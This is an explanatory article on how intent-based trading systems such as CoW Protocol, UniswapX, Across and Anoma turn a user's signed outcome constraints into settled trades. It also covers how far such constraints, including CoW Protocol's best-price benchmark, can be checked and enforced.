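# Stating user intent as checkable outcome constraints: what intent markets show, and whether it works for AI agents

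## What is the difference between an instruction and an outcome constraint?

An instruction specifies a step to take in a task, while an outcome constraint is a condition the result must meet, whatever steps produced it. A principal, the person or organisation delegating the task, can use either. A taxi passenger who calls out each turn is giving instructions. A passenger who asks to reach the station by nine for no more than $30 has set two outcome constraints, and the driver may take any route that meets them.

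Decentralised finance, a group of trading and lending services that run as software on public blockchains, has used outcome constraints at scale since about 2021. A user signs a message called an intent, which states the results the user will accept. Parties called solvers compete to produce one of those results, and software releases the user's money only if the result passes a check. *An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets* (Chitra, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports that one such service, CoW Swap, had handled more than $30 billion since its launch in 2021. *Exploiting Liquidity Exhaustion Attacks in Intent-Based Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026) covers 3.5 million intents, worth over $9.24 billion, on three services that move assets between blockchains, in the five months after 1 June 2025. People who give work to AI agents must also choose between dictating steps and specifying results, and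 intent markets offer several years of evidence on how specifying results turns out.

### One trade, stated two ways

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. A user changes it by sending a transaction, a signed message that those computers execute. A token is a unit of value recorded on the ledger, such as ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, or USDC, which its issuer keeps at one US dollar. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that can hold tokens and moves them only as its code allows. An automated market maker is a smart contract that holds a pool of tokens and trades with anyone, using a formula that changes the price after every trade. Slippage is the difference between the price a user saw when submitting a trade and the price they got. Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit available to anyone who can choose, add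 or reorder transactions around someone else's.

Suppose a user wants to sell 1 ETH and a trading app quotes 2,000 USDC for it. The market may move before the trade goes through, so the user sets a tolerance of 0.5 per cent. The lowest acceptable amount is therefore 2,000 × (1 − 0.005) = 1,990 USDC.

As an instruction, the sale is a call to one function of one smart contract. The user must supply the contract's address, a code that selects the function, and the function's parameters in a fixed encoding, according to *Intent2Tx* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models turn plain requests into Ethereum transactions. As an intent, the sale is one sentence: take 1 ETH from my account if at least 1,990 USDC arrives in it. *Intent-Based Architecture and Their Risks* (Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn, 2023) describes a transaction in general as "do A then B, pay exactly C to get X back" and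 an intent as "I want X and I'm willing to pay up to C".

### The definition of an intent

Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn also give a stricter definition, in which an intent is a signed message that permits a set of state transitions from a given starting state. A state is a complete record of who owns what at one moment, and a state transition is the change from one state to the next. A transaction is an intent that permits exactly one state transition.

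A convenient way to write such a set is as a predicate, a function that returns true or false. For the sale of 1 ETH:

P(before, after) is true when

- the user's ETH after = the user's ETH before − 1, and
- the user's USDC after ≥ the user's USDC before + 1,990.

The trade can settle only if P is true. A result of 1,990, 1,997 or 2,004 USDC passes, while 1,989.99 fails. P does not specify a route, so a solver may sell the ETH to one automated market maker, split it among several, or match the user directly with someone who wants to buy ETH.

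The predicate needs both arguments. If the condition only required the user to end up with at least 1,990 USDC, a user who already held 5,000 could lose the ETH and receive nothing, and the result would still pass.

In response to the essay, Anoma, a project building a general-purpose system for intents, proposed a slightly broader definition. It treats an intent as a relation that takes the whole history of past states and a proposed new state, and returns 0 or 1. A simple sale doesn't need the history, but some conditions do. Chitra and colleagues describe a user who agrees to move a token to another blockchain only if the token's price there has varied by less than some threshold, which can't be checked from a single "before" state. The predicate can also restrict how an outcome is reached. Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn's older examples of intents include permission to act for a user only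 by dealing with listed accounts in listed ways.

Whatever its form, the predicate permits a transaction but doesn't require anyone to carry it out. *SoK* (Stouka, McMenamin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of advance commitments on blockchains, describes it as the conditions under which users let their funds move. If no solver finds a profitable way to meet those conditions, the user keeps the 1 ETH.

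In practice the two kinds of message overlap, because an ordinary swap instruction usually includes an outcome check too. Uniswap (2025), which runs one of the largest automated market makers, tells users that a swap will not execute if the price has moved beyond their slippage tolerance. So the figure of 1,990 USDC can appear in an instruction as well. The instruction needs this check because the amount of USDC depends on the state of the pool when the steps run, which the user does not know in advance. From a given starting state, the instruction has only one possible result, while the intent still allows many for a solver to choose from.

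Even the small leeway in an ordinary swap can cost the user money. Someone who sees the pending sale can sell ETH into the same pool first, which pushes the price down. The user's sale still passes its check at close to 1,990 USDC, nearly 10 USDC less than the quote, and the first seller then buys the ETH back for less than they sold it for. Traders call this a sandwich, and it is a common form of MEV.

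### Constraints and objectives

The user in the example wants as much USDC as possible but will accept 1,990. Maximizing the amount is an objective, since more is always better, while the 1,990 minimum is a constraint, which a result either meets or fails to meet.

CoW Protocol, the system behind CoW Swap, keeps the two apart in its formal description of an order. In CoW Protocol's *What is solving?*, an order consists of an acceptance set S, containing every trade the user would agree to, and a separate function U that measures how good each of those trades is for the user. Let x be the amount bought, y the amount sold, Y the amount on offer, and π the limit price, the worst exchange rate the user will accept, expressed here as ETH paid per USDC received. For an order that must sell everything or nothing,

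S = { (x, −y) : x ≥ y/π, and y is either 0 or Y }

U(x, −y) = x − y/π

With Y = 1 and π = 1/1,990, a completed sale is in S when x ≥ 1,990. Its value to the user, called surplus in the protocol, is U = x − 1,990. The surplus is 14 for a sale at 2,004 USDC, 10 at the quoted price of 2,000, and zero at the limit of 1,990. All three sales are in S. An unfilled order (y = 0) also has zero surplus.

On this scale, selling at exactly 1,990 is worth no more to the user than not selling. That makes sense for a user who has worked out the lowest price they would accept for the ETH. But in CoW Protocol, either the user sets the limit price or the software derives it from a quote and a tolerance, as in the running example. The 1,990 limit is based on a market price and a guess about how far that price might move in the next few minutes, so it is very weak evidence of what the user would consider a good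 deal.

CoW Protocol's *How Intents Are Formed* distinguishes an intention, a quote and an intent. The intention is the desire to sell a certain amount of one token for another. The protocol answers with a quote. The software then subtracts fees and the slippage tolerance, and the user signs the result as the guaranteed minimum, along with details such as the receiving account and an expiry time. (The running example leaves out fees to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.) Sources differ on whether "intent" means the desire or the signed object. CoW Protocol's *Definitions* defines an intent as a user's desire to swap, whereas its *Intents* describes it as "a signed expression of trading constraints". In the Anoma essay, the writer admits to having used the word both for preferences and for a technical object. Software can check only the signed object, so it is best to reserve "intent" for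 that and give the desire another name.

Checking the constraint only requires comparing account balances. Checking the objective would require knowing the best price available anywhere at that moment, which the computers running the blockchain cannot verify, as Chitra and colleagues point out. Intent markets therefore enforce the constraint in code and rely on competition among solvers, usually in an auction, to serve the objective.

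### Older versions of the idea

Stock markets have long had outcome constraints in the form of limit orders. SEC's *Understanding Order Types*, a bulletin for investors from the US securities regulator, defines a limit order as an order to trade "at a specific price or better". An investor who sets a limit of $10 for a share either buys it for $10 or less or doesn't get it. A market order, by contrast, generally executes at once but without a guaranteed price. The sale of 1 ETH for at least 1,990 USDC sets the same kind of condition as a limit order, though the machinery that executes it is different. Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn list limit orders first among earlier examples of intents.

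The closest ancestor of the outcome constraint in computer science is the postcondition, a statement that must be true when a program finishes. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare wanted a way to prove programs correct, and wrote P{Q}R to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it ends. His worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r. The postcondition is that r is smaller than y and that x = r + y × q. It doesn't specify how the program computes q and r, and Hoare concluded that a programmer may always replace one subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion. A solver makes the same kind of substitution when it changes the route of a trade.

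Two of Hoare's qualifications apply to intents as well. His notation covers only programs that finish, much as an intent protects only trades that happen. He also remarked that the postcondition for division was necessary but not sufficient for correctness. For example, a program that set x, r and q to 0 and y to 1 would satisfy it without dividing anything. The condition refers only to final values, so it does not rule out overwriting the inputs x and y. The "before" argument in P closes this gap.

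Hoare's method provides assurance before a program runs, through a proof that covers every run and requires someone to study the program's text. In an intent market, a settlement contract checks each result after a solver produces it, regardless of how the solver found it.

Automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions, took up the idea at about the same time. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Its operator states a goal as a logical formula, and the program searches for a chain of actions that leads from the current state of the world to one in which the formula is true. They render the task "push a box to place b" as

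∃u ( BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b) )

or, in words, there is some u such that u is a box and u is at b. Any box will do. An operator who had a particular box in mind would have to write that into the formula.

Unlike the planner moving boxes, a solver trades for its own profit, so it has a stake in which acceptable result the user gets. Hoare and the designers of STRIPS did not have to deal with this conflict of interest. Because of this conflict, Chitra and colleagues treat the market as a principal-agent problem, the economist's term for the difficulty of getting someone to act in another's interest when their own interest differs and they know more.

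### What the user gains and gives up

The most obvious advantage of an outcome constraint is that the user needs less expertise. Someone who writes an Ethereum transaction by hand has to reason about many smart contracts, keep transactions numbered in order, and hold ETH to pay the processing fee. Apps hide much of this, but the Ethereum project's *Introduction to smart contracts* warns of "blind signing", in which users approve transaction data that they cannot read. A person can read and judge a minimum of 1,990 USDC. This advantage may shrink, since the same page describes new standards that translate transaction data into plain language before the user signs. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on trust between AI agents and blockchains, argues that the advantage also applies to language models, which can readily state a goal with a minimum and a deadline but would struggle to build the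 best sequence of contract calls.

Stating an outcome constraint may also produce better results than giving an instruction. Anoma compares the user to a programmer with a compiler, which turns readable code into machine operations. Dictating each operation would take the programmer longer and usually produce a worse program, because it would rule out efficient sequences that the compiler could have found. The exception is a programmer who knows an optimisation that the compiler lacks. A trader with special knowledge of where to sell has the same reason to prefer an instruction.

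Users also keep custody of their assets, so they do not have to trust a solver with the 1 ETH. The signature authorises only transitions that satisfy the predicate, and on CoW Protocol a smart contract verifies both the signature and the conditions before the trade executes. The solver bears the risk that its chosen route goes wrong, and the user pays no fee for a failed attempt.

In exchange, the user gives up control over how the trade is executed. The solver decides where, with whom, and when to trade before the order expires. Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn were wary of this. They observed that MEV generally harms users when transactions leave a lot of freedom to whoever executes them, and gave slippage limits as an example. Intents leave more freedom than slippage limits do. In the worst case they imagined, a user signs an intent, loses sight of it, and later finds a finished transaction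 with no way of telling who built it or how. That user could confirm that at least 1,990 USDC had arrived, but would find it much harder to establish whether the solver had found a buyer at 2,004 and kept the other 14.

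## How does an intent protocol carry out a signed outcome?

In the sale of 1 ETH, code enforces the signed minimum of 1,990 USDC, and anything above that depends on competition between solvers. Two large trading systems organise this competition differently. CoW Protocol collects bids from solvers and picks the best. Uniswap Labs' UniswapX requests quotes from a few firms and, if none of them fills the order, lowers its price until a solver accepts.

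### An order on CoW Protocol

The sale of 1 ETH starts with a request for a quote. The request contains the two tokens, the amount, the receiving account and how long the order will stay open, such as 1,800 seconds. *CoW Protocol Batch Auctions* (Kutsenko, 2025) explains that a server called the order book sends the request to solvers as if it were an auction with a single order, simulates their answers and returns the best one.

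The user then signs an order to receive at least 1,990 USDC. None of the order's twelve fields specifies a route. Signing is free because the order goes to the order book, not the blockchain. The user must also have given one of the protocol's smart contracts permission to move the token being sold. Solvers never get that permission, according to the *CoW Protocol Documentation* from CoW DAO, which governs the protocol.

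A second server, the autopilot, gathers the open orders into an auction. It drops any order that has expired or whose owner no longer holds the tokens. It also prices each token in ETH, so that everyone measures results on one scale, and leaves out orders for tokens it cannot price. A new auction can start whenever orders change or a new block (the next group of transactions) is added to the ledger. According to Kutsenko, solvers have a time limit of 15 seconds.

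Suppose three solvers bid on the sale. The first would sell the ETH to a single automated market maker and pay the user 1,997 USDC. The second would split the ETH between two market makers and pay 2,001 USDC. The third finds someone else in the same auction who wants to buy 1 ETH for up to 2,012 USDC, and matches the two users at 2,004 USDC. The protocol calls this a coincidence of wants and takes its name from the initials. A direct match avoids the market makers' trading fees, and in this case the buyer also pays 8 USDC less than their limit.

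CoW Protocol gives each sell order in a bid the score

score = (U + f) × p

where U is the user's surplus, f is the protocol's fee and p is the auction's price for the token the user is buying. With no fee and USDC priced at 0.0005 ETH, the three bids score 0.0035, 0.0055 and 0.007 ETH for this sale. The third bid also earns a score for the buyer's order.

The formula counts the protocol's fee but not the money a solver keeps to cover transaction costs. In CoW DAO's example, a user sells 1 WETH, a tokenised form of ETH. The solver keeps 0.001 WETH for costs and sells the other 0.999 for 3,005 USDC. It sets aside 5 USDC as the protocol's fee and pays the user 3,000. A solver that kept more WETH would have less to sell, so its score would fall.

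The autopilot recalculates every score before it chooses. It first finds the best bid for each direction of trade (ETH to USDC is one, USDC to ETH another). It then discards any bid on a group of orders that would give a worse result in any direction than the best bid for that direction, and picks the combination with the highest total score. Several solvers can win parts of one auction. Within a single solution, everyone trading the same two tokens in the same direction gets the same price, so a solver gains nothing by changing the sequence of those trades.

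On Ethereum, the winner has three blocks, or about 36 seconds, to settle. If it misses the deadline, the order goes into the next auction. To settle, the solver sends the settlement contract one transaction containing the signed orders, the prices at which they will trade, and a list of calls to other contracts, such as the market makers it wants to use. Only solvers on an approved list may do this. CoW DAO's *GPv2Settlement* lists what the contract checks about each order:

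- the signature matches the user's account;
- the order has not expired;
- nobody has filled it already;
- the price is equal to or better than the one the user signed.

If every check passes, the contract takes in the 1 ETH, makes the solver's calls and pays out the USDC. Otherwise, the transaction fails. When a market maker delivers slightly less than the solver expected, the contract may cover the shortfall from a small stock of tokens it holds, and CoW DAO then charges the solver for it in its weekly accounts.

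The contract checks the price against the user's limit of 1,990 USDC, not the winning bid of 2,004, so a solver could win with that bid and settle at 1,991. Software outside the blockchain compares each settlement with the winning bid, and CoW DAO can bar the solver immediately if the two differ. The contract therefore guarantees the user the first 1,990 USDC, but the user relies on the protocol's operators for the other 14.

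### An order on UniswapX

When a user enters a swap, UniswapX also begins with quotes: Uniswap Labs asks a group of approved trading firms, called quoters, for a price and compares the best one with what its ordinary pools would pay. If the quoters' price is better, the app offers the user an intent. Uniswap Labs' *Auction Types* explains that the user's signature covers the parameters of an auction, including the lowest amount the user will accept.

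Up to 30 seconds can pass between the quote and the signature, so Uniswap Labs then asks the quoters again for a final price. The highest bidder gets the exclusive right to fill the order for about 24 seconds on Ethereum, or 2 to 4 seconds on faster blockchains. Some orders let another solver fill the order during that period by paying the user more. Many swaps end at this stage, according to Uniswap Labs (2025).

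A quoter can still back out, for example because the price of ETH has dropped. The order then goes to a Dutch auction, in which the price starts high and falls until someone accepts. If no quoter offers enough, the order goes straight to the auction. Uniswap Labs calls backing out "fading" and temporarily stops sending requests to quoters that do it.

Suppose ETH rises a little after the user signs, and the best final quote is 2,010 USDC, but the winning quoter backs out. The auction opens at 2,010, and the amount that a solver must pay the user falls to the signed minimum of 1,990 over 60 seconds. If it falls in a straight line, the amount after t seconds is

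p(t) = 2,010 − (20/60) × t = 2,010 − t/3

A solver that can get 2,006 USDC for the ETH and wants to keep 2 will wait until p(t) = 2,004. That happens at t = 3 × (2,010 − 2,004) = 18 seconds. The user receives 2,004 USDC, a surplus of 14.

The solver would earn another USDC for every 3 seconds it kept waiting, up to 16 at the end of the auction, but it fills early because a rival might fill first. A rival that could get 2,007 and wanted the same margin would fill at 2,005, after 15 seconds, and the first solver would earn nothing. A solver that knew it had no rivals would wait the full minute and pay 1,990.

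In a real auction, the amount falls in steps, one per block. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so if the auction starts with a block, the amounts on offer are 2,010, 2,006, 2,002, 1,998 and so on. A solver that insists on a margin of 2 cannot fill at 18 seconds and has to wait for the block at 24 seconds, when it owes the user only 2,002. The user gets 2 USDC less because of the wait. On blockchains that add a block every second or less, the steps are much smaller.

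The falling price is part of the outcome constraint. According to Uniswap Labs' *UniswapX Overview*, the signed message allows the user's tokens to move only if the amounts match the curve. A payment of 2,004 USDC after 15 seconds would fail, even though it is well above 1,990, because the curve still requires 2,005. CoW Protocol's contract has no such moving minimum. But the curve's protection depends on its starting price, which Uniswap Labs currently adjusts after the user signs. The adjusted price can't go below the signed minimum.

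Anyone may fill an order once the exclusive period ends, whereas CoW Protocol admits only approved solvers. CoW DAO says it restricts access because the settlement contract holds fees and lets solvers call any other contract, so a malicious solver could steal from it. Approved solvers must therefore post a bond.

Uniswap Labs reports that 80 per cent of UniswapX swaps have settled at a better price than the user's quote. This is some evidence that solvers compete, but it compares the settled price with the company's own quote, not with the best price available elsewhere at the time.

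### Why one blockchain makes checking easy

Both systems depend on atomic settlement, which means a blockchain transaction either takes effect completely or does nothing except incur a processing fee. Suppose a solver's transaction takes the user's 1 ETH and sells it to a market maker, but another trade executes first and the sale brings in only 1,985 USDC. If nothing else makes up the shortfall, the required payment to the user fails, which reverses every earlier step in the transaction. The user keeps the 1 ETH, the market maker keeps its USDC, and the solver still pays the processing fee.

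The contract can therefore run the solver's route first, check the result, and undo the route if the result is too low. This requires no prediction of whether the route will work and no explanation of why it failed. Few other kinds of delegated work can be undone after a failed check. For example, a passenger whose taxi reaches the station too late can refuse to pay, but will still have missed the train.

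Flash loans show how much protection atomicity can provide. As CoW DAO describes them, a lender gives tokens to a stranger, without collateral, on condition that the stranger repays them within the same transaction. If the repayment falls short, the transaction fails and the loan is undone. An ordinary lender has to judge the borrower in advance because the money may be gone by the time the borrower defaults.

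Atomicity covers only what happens on that blockchain. A solver might buy USDC on a conventional exchange to fill the order from its own stock. If its transaction then fails, the purchase still stands, and the solver, rather than the user, bears any loss.

### What changes across two blockchains

No single transaction can run on two blockchains. Suppose a user has 2,000 USDC on Arbitrum and wants at least 1,998 USDC on Base, another blockchain. A contract on Arbitrum cannot read account balances on Base, so it cannot directly check whether the money has arrived. If the contract paid the solver at the start, the solver could keep the 2,000 USDC and deliver nothing. Instead, the solver usually pays the user first with its own money, and the contract holds the user's deposit until it has some evidence of delivery.

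ERC-7683 is a proposed standard for orders of this kind, meant to let different systems share the same solvers. In the April 2024 draft, Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP-7683*, an order can be translated into a common format that any solver can read. The format shows what the user gives up, what must arrive in which account on which blockchain, and what the solver receives in return. It also includes separate deadlines for starting the order and for delivery. The draft leaves the difficult part, how the first blockchain learns about the delivery, to each system. The Open Intents Framework, shared software for cross-blockchain intents, reached production during 2025, according to Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Priorities Update 2026* (2026).

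A message can supply the evidence. In Eco's system, which follows ERC-7683, one contract holds the user's funds on the first blockchain and another produces a proof of delivery on the second. The check is only as reliable as the proof and the channel that carries it.

Across, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, uses a dispute period instead. OpenZeppelin's *Across Protocol V5 Bridging System Audit* (2026) outlines the basic arrangement. The user locks 2,000 USDC in a contract on Arbitrum. A relayer (Across's term for a solver) sends 1,998 USDC of its own to the user's account on Base, then must wait to be repaid.

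A participant called a dataworker arranges repayment by collecting many deliveries into a bundle and posting a short cryptographic summary of it on Ethereum, along with a bond. A challenge period follows, lasting two hours by default according to Mintlify's *Protocol Flow*. Across' *Validating Root Bundles* explains how anyone can check the bundle during that time by replaying the public records of every blockchain involved and recomputing the summary. Each delivery must match a real deposit's tokens, amounts, blockchains and recipient, and appear only once.

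Someone who finds an error can dispute the bundle by posting a bond of their own, typically about 0.45 ETH. People who hold the token of UMA, a separate system for settling disputes, then vote on whether the bundle was valid. Across' *Disputing Root Bundles* says the losing side's bond goes to the winner. If nobody disputes the bundle, the contract accepts it and repays the relayers from a shared pool of money.

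Here the contract checks only whether anyone raised a dispute in time and, if so, how the vote went, whereas on a single blockchain it checks the result itself. According to Across, one honest validator is enough to catch an invalid bundle, but the voters must still decide the dispute correctly. A user whose order has been filled already has the money by then, so the remaining risk falls on the relayers waiting for repayment and on the people who supply the shared pool. The relayer in the example ties up 1,998 USDC for more than two hours in return for at most 2 USDC, or about 0.1 per cent.

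Failure is also harder to undo. If no relayer takes an order, Across can fill it more slowly from its own reserves, and if nobody can fill it, the user gets a refund on the first blockchain. In its July 2026 audit, OpenZeppelin found a case in a newer layer of the system that neither remedy covers. Tokens may reach the second blockchain through another company's bridge before the contract compares the amount with the user's minimum. If too little arrives, the check fails as it should, but the tokens have already moved and the user cannot sign a new quote for the same step, so the funds stay stuck until an administrator releases them. On one blockchain, the same failed check would have returned the user's money within the transaction.

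### Anoma and arbitrary conditions

Users can sign only a narrow range of conditions on these services. Each CoW Protocol order exchanges one token for one other. Users can attach extra actions, called hooks, such as withdrawing tokens from a savings contract before the sale or depositing the proceeds afterwards. Hooks are instructions rather than outcome constraints. CoW DAO's rules require a solver to attempt each hook, but the solver does not break the rules if the hook fails. The settlement contract does not enforce hooks either. A user who signs "sell my ETH, then deposit the proceeds" is therefore guaranteed a minimum price but not the deposit.

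Anoma wants to let users sign almost any condition. *Anoma as the universal intent machine for Ethereum*, written by one of its co-founders, proposes a common format in which an intent can be anything a computer can evaluate. For instance, a user could offer USDC for ETH and accept delivery on any of three blockchains, whichever gives the best deal. The format standardises how to verify that a result meets the condition, but not how to find such a result.

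To do this, Anoma replaces the usual way blockchains store information. An ordinary smart contract contains the code that calculates each new state. Anoma instead stores assets and other data as units called resources, which it says "only specify how state transitions are verified". Resources can't be edited, so a transaction consumes existing ones and creates new ones. The system records each consumed resource so that nobody can use it twice.

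A solver can work out the new resources on its own computers, using any method. It then needs to show that the result obeys the rules of every resource involved. Anoma does this with software from RISC Zero that produces a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. A contract on Ethereum checks the proof without running the program again. The proof can also hide the underlying data. Anoma suggests, for example, an application that would let people pledge money to a project on conditions they keep private.

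Anoma has built part of this. The contract that checks proofs is live on Ethereum, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, and AnomaPay, a private payments service, has opened a limited test version on Base. Anoma's roadmap also included a network that passes intents from computer to computer until a solver picks them up, and a way for users to specify in the intent whom they trust to transmit, store and order their data. The launches Anoma has announced on these four blockchains do not include that wider network.

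In November 2026, AnomaPay paused the component that verifies proofs after someone identified a vulnerability in its proof system, according to EconoTimes' *AnomaPay Users Await Fund Access After Verifier Pause* (2026). Two security firms had audited Anoma's contract and its RISC Zero software before the Ethereum launch. The company said that deposits were safe and that it expected balances to move automatically after an upgrade. Until then, users could not access their money because the pause blocked valid proofs as well as false ones.

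## How much of what a user wants can be checked?

CoW Protocol's contract compares the amount the user receives with a fixed minimum, and UniswapX's contract compares it with a minimum that falls over time. Users want more than these minimums guarantee, including the best price available and, for most, a trade that doesn't harm anyone else. Software can check only some of these wishes, and how complicated a wish sounds is a poor guide to whether software can check it.

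Chitra and colleagues contrast two intents. One asks for the largest available amount of a token. The other, the earlier example, moves a token to another blockchain only if the variance of its price on named trading venues is low enough. The other blockchain's computers can verify the variance condition afterwards, but not whether the amount was the largest available, even though the variance condition sounds harder to verify.

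### Why a minimum is easier to check than a maximum

Variance can be calculated from recorded prices. Suppose the last four prices on the named venues were 2,000, 2,002, 1,998 and 2,000 USDC. Their mean is 2,000 and their variance is (0 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2. If the user's threshold is 5, the transfer may go ahead. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same records will get the same answer.

A minimum price is even simpler. Suppose a user sells 1 ETH. Let x be the USDC they receive, and let out(r) be the USDC they would have received through some route r.

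- Minimum: x ≥ 1,990
- Maximum: x ≥ out(r) for every available route r

Checking that a solver delivered at least the minimum takes one comparison, but checking that it delivered the maximum possible would require a complete list of routes, which nobody can compile. Public market makers record their prices on the ledger, but a solver could also have sold the ETH on a conventional exchange or to a trading firm with its own stock of USDC. There is no record of what that firm would have paid if someone had asked. If a solver delivers 2,004 USDC, nobody can tell from the ledger whether it found the best price or missed a buyer at 2,030.

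It is much easier to show that a price was not the best than that it was. A single route that would have paid 2,010 USDC proves that 2,004 was not the maximum. CoW Protocol's two attempts to check price quality both rely on this asymmetry, looking for a better alternative and treating the price as acceptable if none turns up.

The variance condition is also checkable because the user asked about a fixed list of venues. If the price swings wildly on a venue outside the list, the condition still holds. Users can make many wishes checkable by narrowing them in this way, but the check then covers only the narrower wish. A minimum price has the same weakness, since it protects the user only if the number they sign is high enough. In March 2026, a user lost about $50 million on an order that a solver filled as signed.

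### What the predicate leaves out

The predicate for the sale of 1 ETH covers only the user's ETH and USDC. On its own, it would permit a transaction that paid the user 1,990 USDC and emptied their account of every other token. According to CoW DAO, a separate rule prevents this by letting the protocol move only tokens that the user has signed an order to sell.

The predicate also doesn't constrain anyone else's balance. *CIP-55*, a proposal to CoW DAO's voters about a solver called GlueX, followed an attack on a contract that cost the protocol some of its stored fees. It recommended transferring $76,783 from a pool of bonds that solvers deposit in case they cause damage. A user's limit price doesn't protect the protocol's stored fees, so every order could have passed its check while the protocol lost money.

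A user could add conditions to rule out particular harms if they thought of each harm in advance and software could test for it. But users have little reason to add conditions that protect strangers, because each condition rules out some routes and so might get the user a worse price.

CoW DAO has dealt with this by putting many of its rules outside the contract. Its *Solver competition rules* sorts them by who or what enforces them: the smart contract, the software that runs the auction, or the DAO's members, who vote on what it calls social consensus rules. The social consensus rules ban inflating a bid's score with fake tokens and shifting surplus from one user to another. They also ban "other malicious behavior", which lets the DAO punish intentional harm that the other rules don't list. A smart contract couldn't enforce a ban that broad, because someone has to judge whether there was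 harm and whether the solver intended it.

### CoW Protocol's benchmark price

Under one of the social consensus rules, the benchmark for price quality is the best price from a fixed list of public sources instead of the best price available anywhere. CoW Protocol calls this benchmark EBBO (Ethereum's Best Bid and Offer), after the National Best Bid and Offer, a standard in traditional finance. *Towards formalizing EBBO rules* describes that standard as making brokers look for the best deal across several exchanges.

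On Ethereum, the list covers market makers run by Uniswap, Sushiswap, Swapr, Balancer and Pancakeswap. A route can go directly from the token sold to the token bought, or through one of eight common tokens such as WETH or USDC. The rule allows for splitting a trade among several routes, which can make a large difference.

*Towards formalizing EBBO rules*, a post on the DAO's forum, gives the example of a user who wants to sell 100 WETH for COW, the DAO's own token. One pool holds 100 WETH and 1 million COW. The only other route trades WETH for a token called GNO, then GNO for COW. Selling everything through the first pool yields about 500,000 COW, and selling everything through GNO yields about 333,000. Splitting the order yields more because each trade worsens the price in its pool. Selling two-thirds through the first pool and one-third through GNO yields about 600,000 COW, which is the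 benchmark. If the user had signed a minimum of 480,000 COW, a solver that used only the first pool would pass the contract's check but deliver about 100,000 COW less than the benchmark.

Competition usually prevents this, because another solver would find the better split and win. According to the post, competition may not prevent it when few solvers bid on an order, or when a solver bids on a batch of several orders and wins with a high total even though one user in the batch gets a poor price.

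Chris, Angelidakis and Henneke (2024), in *CIP-52*, set out a procedure for enforcing the benchmark, after a large trade had settled at a poor price. Anyone can report a violation within three months, and the protocol's core team also monitors trades. To establish a violation, the team needs a certificate. This is a specific route, using only the listed sources, that would have given the user more at a specific moment between the start of the auction and settlement. The moment is a position within a block, because each transaction in a block can change prices. The shortfall is then

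shortfall = surplus on the certificate's route − surplus the user received

Suppose the solver in the sale of 1 ETH paid the user 1,996 USDC, a surplus of 6 over the signed minimum. The core team finds a listed route that would have paid 2,001 USDC just after the auction began, a surplus of 11. The solver then has 72 hours to send the user the 5 USDC shortfall.

But if ETH fell after the auction began, the route that would have paid 2,001 may no longer have been available when the solver traded. The solver can therefore challenge the certificate within the same 72 hours by naming a different block and position. The core team may then calculate a new certificate for that moment. If the best listed route would have paid 1,998 by then, the shortfall is 2 USDC, and if it would have paid 1,995, there is no violation. The solver gets only one challenge, and the time it spends waiting for the new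 certificate doesn't count towards its deadline for paying.

An earlier draft of *CIP-52* gave the accuser more of this work. A certificate had to include a route for every block between the auction and settlement, and the lowest surplus among those routes became the reference. One commenter objected that this was too much work, and that prices at the start of a block could differ from any a solver could have obtained mid-block. Chris and colleagues adopted the single-moment certificate instead and left the accused solver to find a more favourable moment. The solver knows which prices it used and has the strongest motive to look. In the example, a solver that picked the best moment for its defence would owe 2 USDC under either version.

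If a solver doesn't pay, the protocol bars it from auctions and the core team publishes its calculation on the DAO's forum. After another 72 hours, the matter goes to a vote. If the vote passes, the user receives the refund from the solver's bond. Otherwise, the solver is reinstated. CoW DAO's *EBBO violations* also allows the protocol to bar a solver when there is reasonable concern that it may do more damage. There is no minimum shortfall, because solvers could aim to stay just below one.

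The contract enforces the limit price immediately, but enforcing the benchmark against a solver that refuses to pay requires somebody to notice the problem and then takes at least six days plus the vote.

### Objections to the benchmark

Solvers raised several objections when *Towards formalizing EBBO rules* first proposed a formal test. One complained that it would hold solvers responsible for price movements they couldn't control, and only when those movements counted against them. The post had tried to prevent this by having a solver fail the test only if the benchmark beat its price at every block, so a solver that matched the benchmark when the auction began would be safe. The right to challenge a certificate now serves the same purpose.

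Several commenters wondered why the protocol didn't calculate the benchmark before the auction and raise each order's limit price to match. That would have been an improvement, because the contract could then have enforced the benchmark as an ordinary minimum. But more than 2,000 orders were open at once, and finding the best route for all of them would probably have taken well over the few seconds available.

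Another suggestion was to use the quotes that solvers already provide when a user places an order. Quotes go out of date for the same reason certificates do, and they may also be dishonest. *CIP-72* (harisang, felixhenneke and hchone, 2025) reported that many solvers had given overly optimistic quotes and then failed to match them with bids. A benchmark based on quotes could punish a solver for delivering a fair price when a rival had promised an impossible one.

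One commenter rejected the idea that solvers should police themselves. About 68 per cent of solutions earned less than 0.001 ETH, while a failed transaction could cost a solver 0.01 ETH. The commenter argued that businesses with such thin margins couldn't reasonably be expected to withhold bids that the protocol's own ranking would have chosen, and that if the benchmark mattered, the protocol should apply it before picking a winner. This seems right, because the protocol was rewarding solvers for the highest total surplus and then penalising some of them for how they had achieved it. A reply from the protocol's side conceded that the ranking sometimes encouraged violations.

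The list of sources can also set the benchmark much too low. In early 2025, a user sold WETH for cbBTC, a token that tracks the price of bitcoin, and received 29.6442 cbBTC. The best route under the benchmark's rules would have paid only 25.97, while a slightly more complicated route through Uniswap alone would have paid about 29.67. According to *Recent surplus shifting issues involving CoW AMMs*, the solver had found a better price than any of these but had given most of the gain to an automated market maker in the same batch.

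The user's trade therefore passed the contract's check and beat the benchmark by more than 3.6 cbBTC. It would still have beaten the benchmark if the solver had paid 12 per cent less. The core team had to rely on the separate ban on shifting surplus to get the user a refund. It used the Uniswap route to calculate a minimum refund of about 0.026 cbBTC, then worth 0.86 ETH. The team had received alerts about some trades of this kind but had been too busy to investigate them promptly.

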